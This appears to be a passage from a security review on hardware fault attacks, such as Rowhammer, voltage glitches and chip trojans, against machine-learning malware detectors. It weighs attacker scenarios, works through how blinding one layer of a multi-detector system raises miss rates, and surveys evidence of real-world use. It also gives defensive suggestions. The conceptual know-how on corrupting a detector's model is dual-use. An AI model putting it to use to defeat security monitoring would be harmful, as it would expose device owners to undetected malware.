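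Most failures happened before the tools could test whether the memory was vulnerable. A Rowhammer tool usually has to work out how the processor spreads addresses across the memory chips, and the automatic test succeeded at this on only 371 computers. An attacker who adapted the tools to a particular machine could do better. The tools also covered DDR5 poorly, so the share of vulnerable DDR5 machines may be higher than measured.

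However, every tool that worked well on DDR4 needed a memory setting that the USB system switched on in advance. Changing this setting on a normal computer usually requires elevated rights, so malware running as an ordinary program would probably succeed less often with these tools. The 11.3% also includes any bit flip, whether or not an attacker could use it. Heckel and colleagues still consider a share of 10% to 20% large enough to interest real attackers.

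### If the attacker already controls the kernel

On an ordinary PC, an attacker with kernel control rarely has a good reason to cause a hardware fault, because they can interfere with security software directly. Costales and colleagues' attack needed only administrator rights and was more precise than any of the Rowhammer backdoors. This is the main argument for scepticism about hardware attacks, but it doesn't apply to attackers who lack kernel control or to detectors that kernel control doesn't reach.

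Running a detector in an enclave, on a separate circuit or in an external power monitor can keep it out of the kernel's reach. A fault may then do what software can't, as *Plundervolt* did when it corrupted calculations inside Intel's SGX. This isolation is probably the strongest reason to use a hardware attack on the detector itself, but it is often incomplete. If the detector relies on the operating system for evidence or to deliver alarms, an attacker who controls the kernel can falsify the evidence or block the alarms without touching the detector.

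Malware that starts as an ordinary program has no kernel control, but Rowhammer can provide it, as *Phoenix* and GPUThor showed. The attacker can then use software to deal with the detector. But before it gains that control, the malware must get past the file checks to run, then stay undetected while it searches for weak cells and hammers them. A counter-based detector would be well suited to catching it at this stage.

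A thief, or someone alone with a device for an hour, may have physical access but no password. Cameras and industrial controllers are often unattended, and many have no DRAM for Rowhammer to disturb, so a voltage or electromagnetic fault could be the only way to change the detector's verdict. But most such faults last an instant, and a detector that checks running programs repeatedly would check the same program again soon afterwards. Physical access is more useful for extracting the model than for changing its verdicts.

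An attacker on a shared machine can have complete control of one virtual machine and no control over the others. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) describes how bit flips from *Phoenix* could corrupt another virtual machine's encryption keys and break the protection of its remote logins. Such flips could in principle also damage that machine's malware detector. Laptops and phones are seldom shared in this way, but some companies run their employees' desktops as virtual machines in a data centre, and security vendors run large models in the cloud. Even in those settings, an attacker would probably target the keys rather than the detector.

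An attacker in the supply chain acts before the owner has installed anything, so they don't need kernel control of the finished device. A chip trojan also remains even if the owner reinstalls all the software. But there are easier ways into the supply chain than through a chip factory. D'Onghia and colleagues point out that an employee who labels a vendor's training data could plant a backdoor, and that some antivirus products contain detection engines bought from competitors. A chip trojan makes most sense for a state whose target vets its software carefully but has no way to inspect its chips.

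### One detector among several

Blinding one detector does less damage if another is still working. Suppose a device has a file model and a behaviour monitor, and raises an alarm if either flags a program. If each misses 10% of malware and their misses are independent, 1% of malware gets past both (0.1 × 0.1). An attacker who blinds one detector raises that share to 10%, so out of 1,000 malicious programs, 100 get through instead of 10.

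In practice, misses are seldom independent, because malware that is unusual in one respect is often unusual in others. If the monitor also misses a share c of the programs that the file model misses, the two together miss 0.1 × c. The more their misses overlap, the less an attacker gains by blinding one of them:

| Overlap of the misses (c) | Missed with both working | Missed with one blinded | Increase |
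|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 10% | Tenfold |
| 30% | 3% | 10% | About threefold |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | Twofold |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | None |

In the last row, the attacker gains nothing only because the second detector was already adding nothing, so the result should not reassure the defender.

A fault can also help an attacker without making a detector miss all malware. The worst simulated fault in the J48 decision tree raised its miss rate from 3% to about 63%. If the tree were combined with an independent detector that misses 10% of malware, the two together would miss about 6.3% instead of 0.3%.

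All of this assumes that every program goes through both checks. Many products save time by running the fastest checks first and stopping once one gives a high-confidence result. Vendors keep the details of their detectors secret, so Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built an open detector of this type in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. It checks signatures first, then applies decision trees to file features, and finally uses a neural network to classify the program's behaviour in an emulator.

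In the standard version, every file that the first two layers don't flag goes to the emulator. This took at least four seconds per file on average. Faster versions also let the decision trees clear a file when its score is very low, which cut the time to about a tenth. One of them still caught about 96% of ordinary malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%.

The team then altered the files of 700 malicious programs to evade the detector. In the standard version, the signatures stopped about 75% of the altered files when the attacker didn't know the signatures, but only about 25% when the attacker did. In the version that cleared files most readily, an attacker could get past the whole system by fooling the decision trees alone. That version's behaviour network, which the team had trained on the fewest examples, stopped almost none of the files that reached it.

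The same shortcut would make a hardware fault more damaging, although Ponte and colleagues didn't test this. If a fault pushed all the file model's scores close to zero, the model would clear every program that the signatures didn't recognise, and those programs would never reach the behaviour network. The miss rate for them would be 100%, instead of the 10% in the worked example. A vendor can limit this by sending a random sample of cleared files through the full set of checks. If the later checks suddenly start finding malware in that sample, something is wrong with the file model.

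### Evidence of use outside laboratories

Eleven years after Rowhammer's discovery, Heckel, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025) knew of no attack outside academia that had used it. Their paper, *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks*, reviews 32 papers on Rowhammer attacks and finds recurring problems, including small samples of memory, overestimates of what attackers can do, and unrealistic scenarios. None of the studies of fault injection, side channels and chip trojans in the preceding sections reports a criminal attack on a malware detector.

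The absence of evidence for such attacks doesn't prove that they never happen. A flipped bit in memory disappears when the device restarts, and malware that gets past a damaged detector looks like an ordinary miss, so an investigator would have little reason to suspect the hardware. A better reason to expect few such attacks is that criminals have easier methods.

The real cases in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), fit that expectation. In one, people made more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face-recognition service ID.me in the second half of 2020, using masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. In another, researchers found 100 deliberately altered pages among 4,600 that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked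 or blurred images instead of calculating the best change. For malware classifiers, the taxonomy lists only demonstrations by researchers, which "did not result in attacks in the wild".

Vassilev and colleagues list control of a model's parameters as a possible attacker capability, but they leave attacks on the platform that runs the model to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. A Rowhammer backdoor involves both, because it changes the model through a weakness in the platform. A vendor that assigns machine-learning security and platform security to separate teams could easily overlook it.

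Ponte and colleagues note that independent public benchmarks, such as those of the German laboratory AV-TEST, report detection rates and false alarms but not resistance to deliberate evasion. A high score is therefore no evidence that a product would withstand a carefully altered file, let alone detect a flipped bit in its own model.
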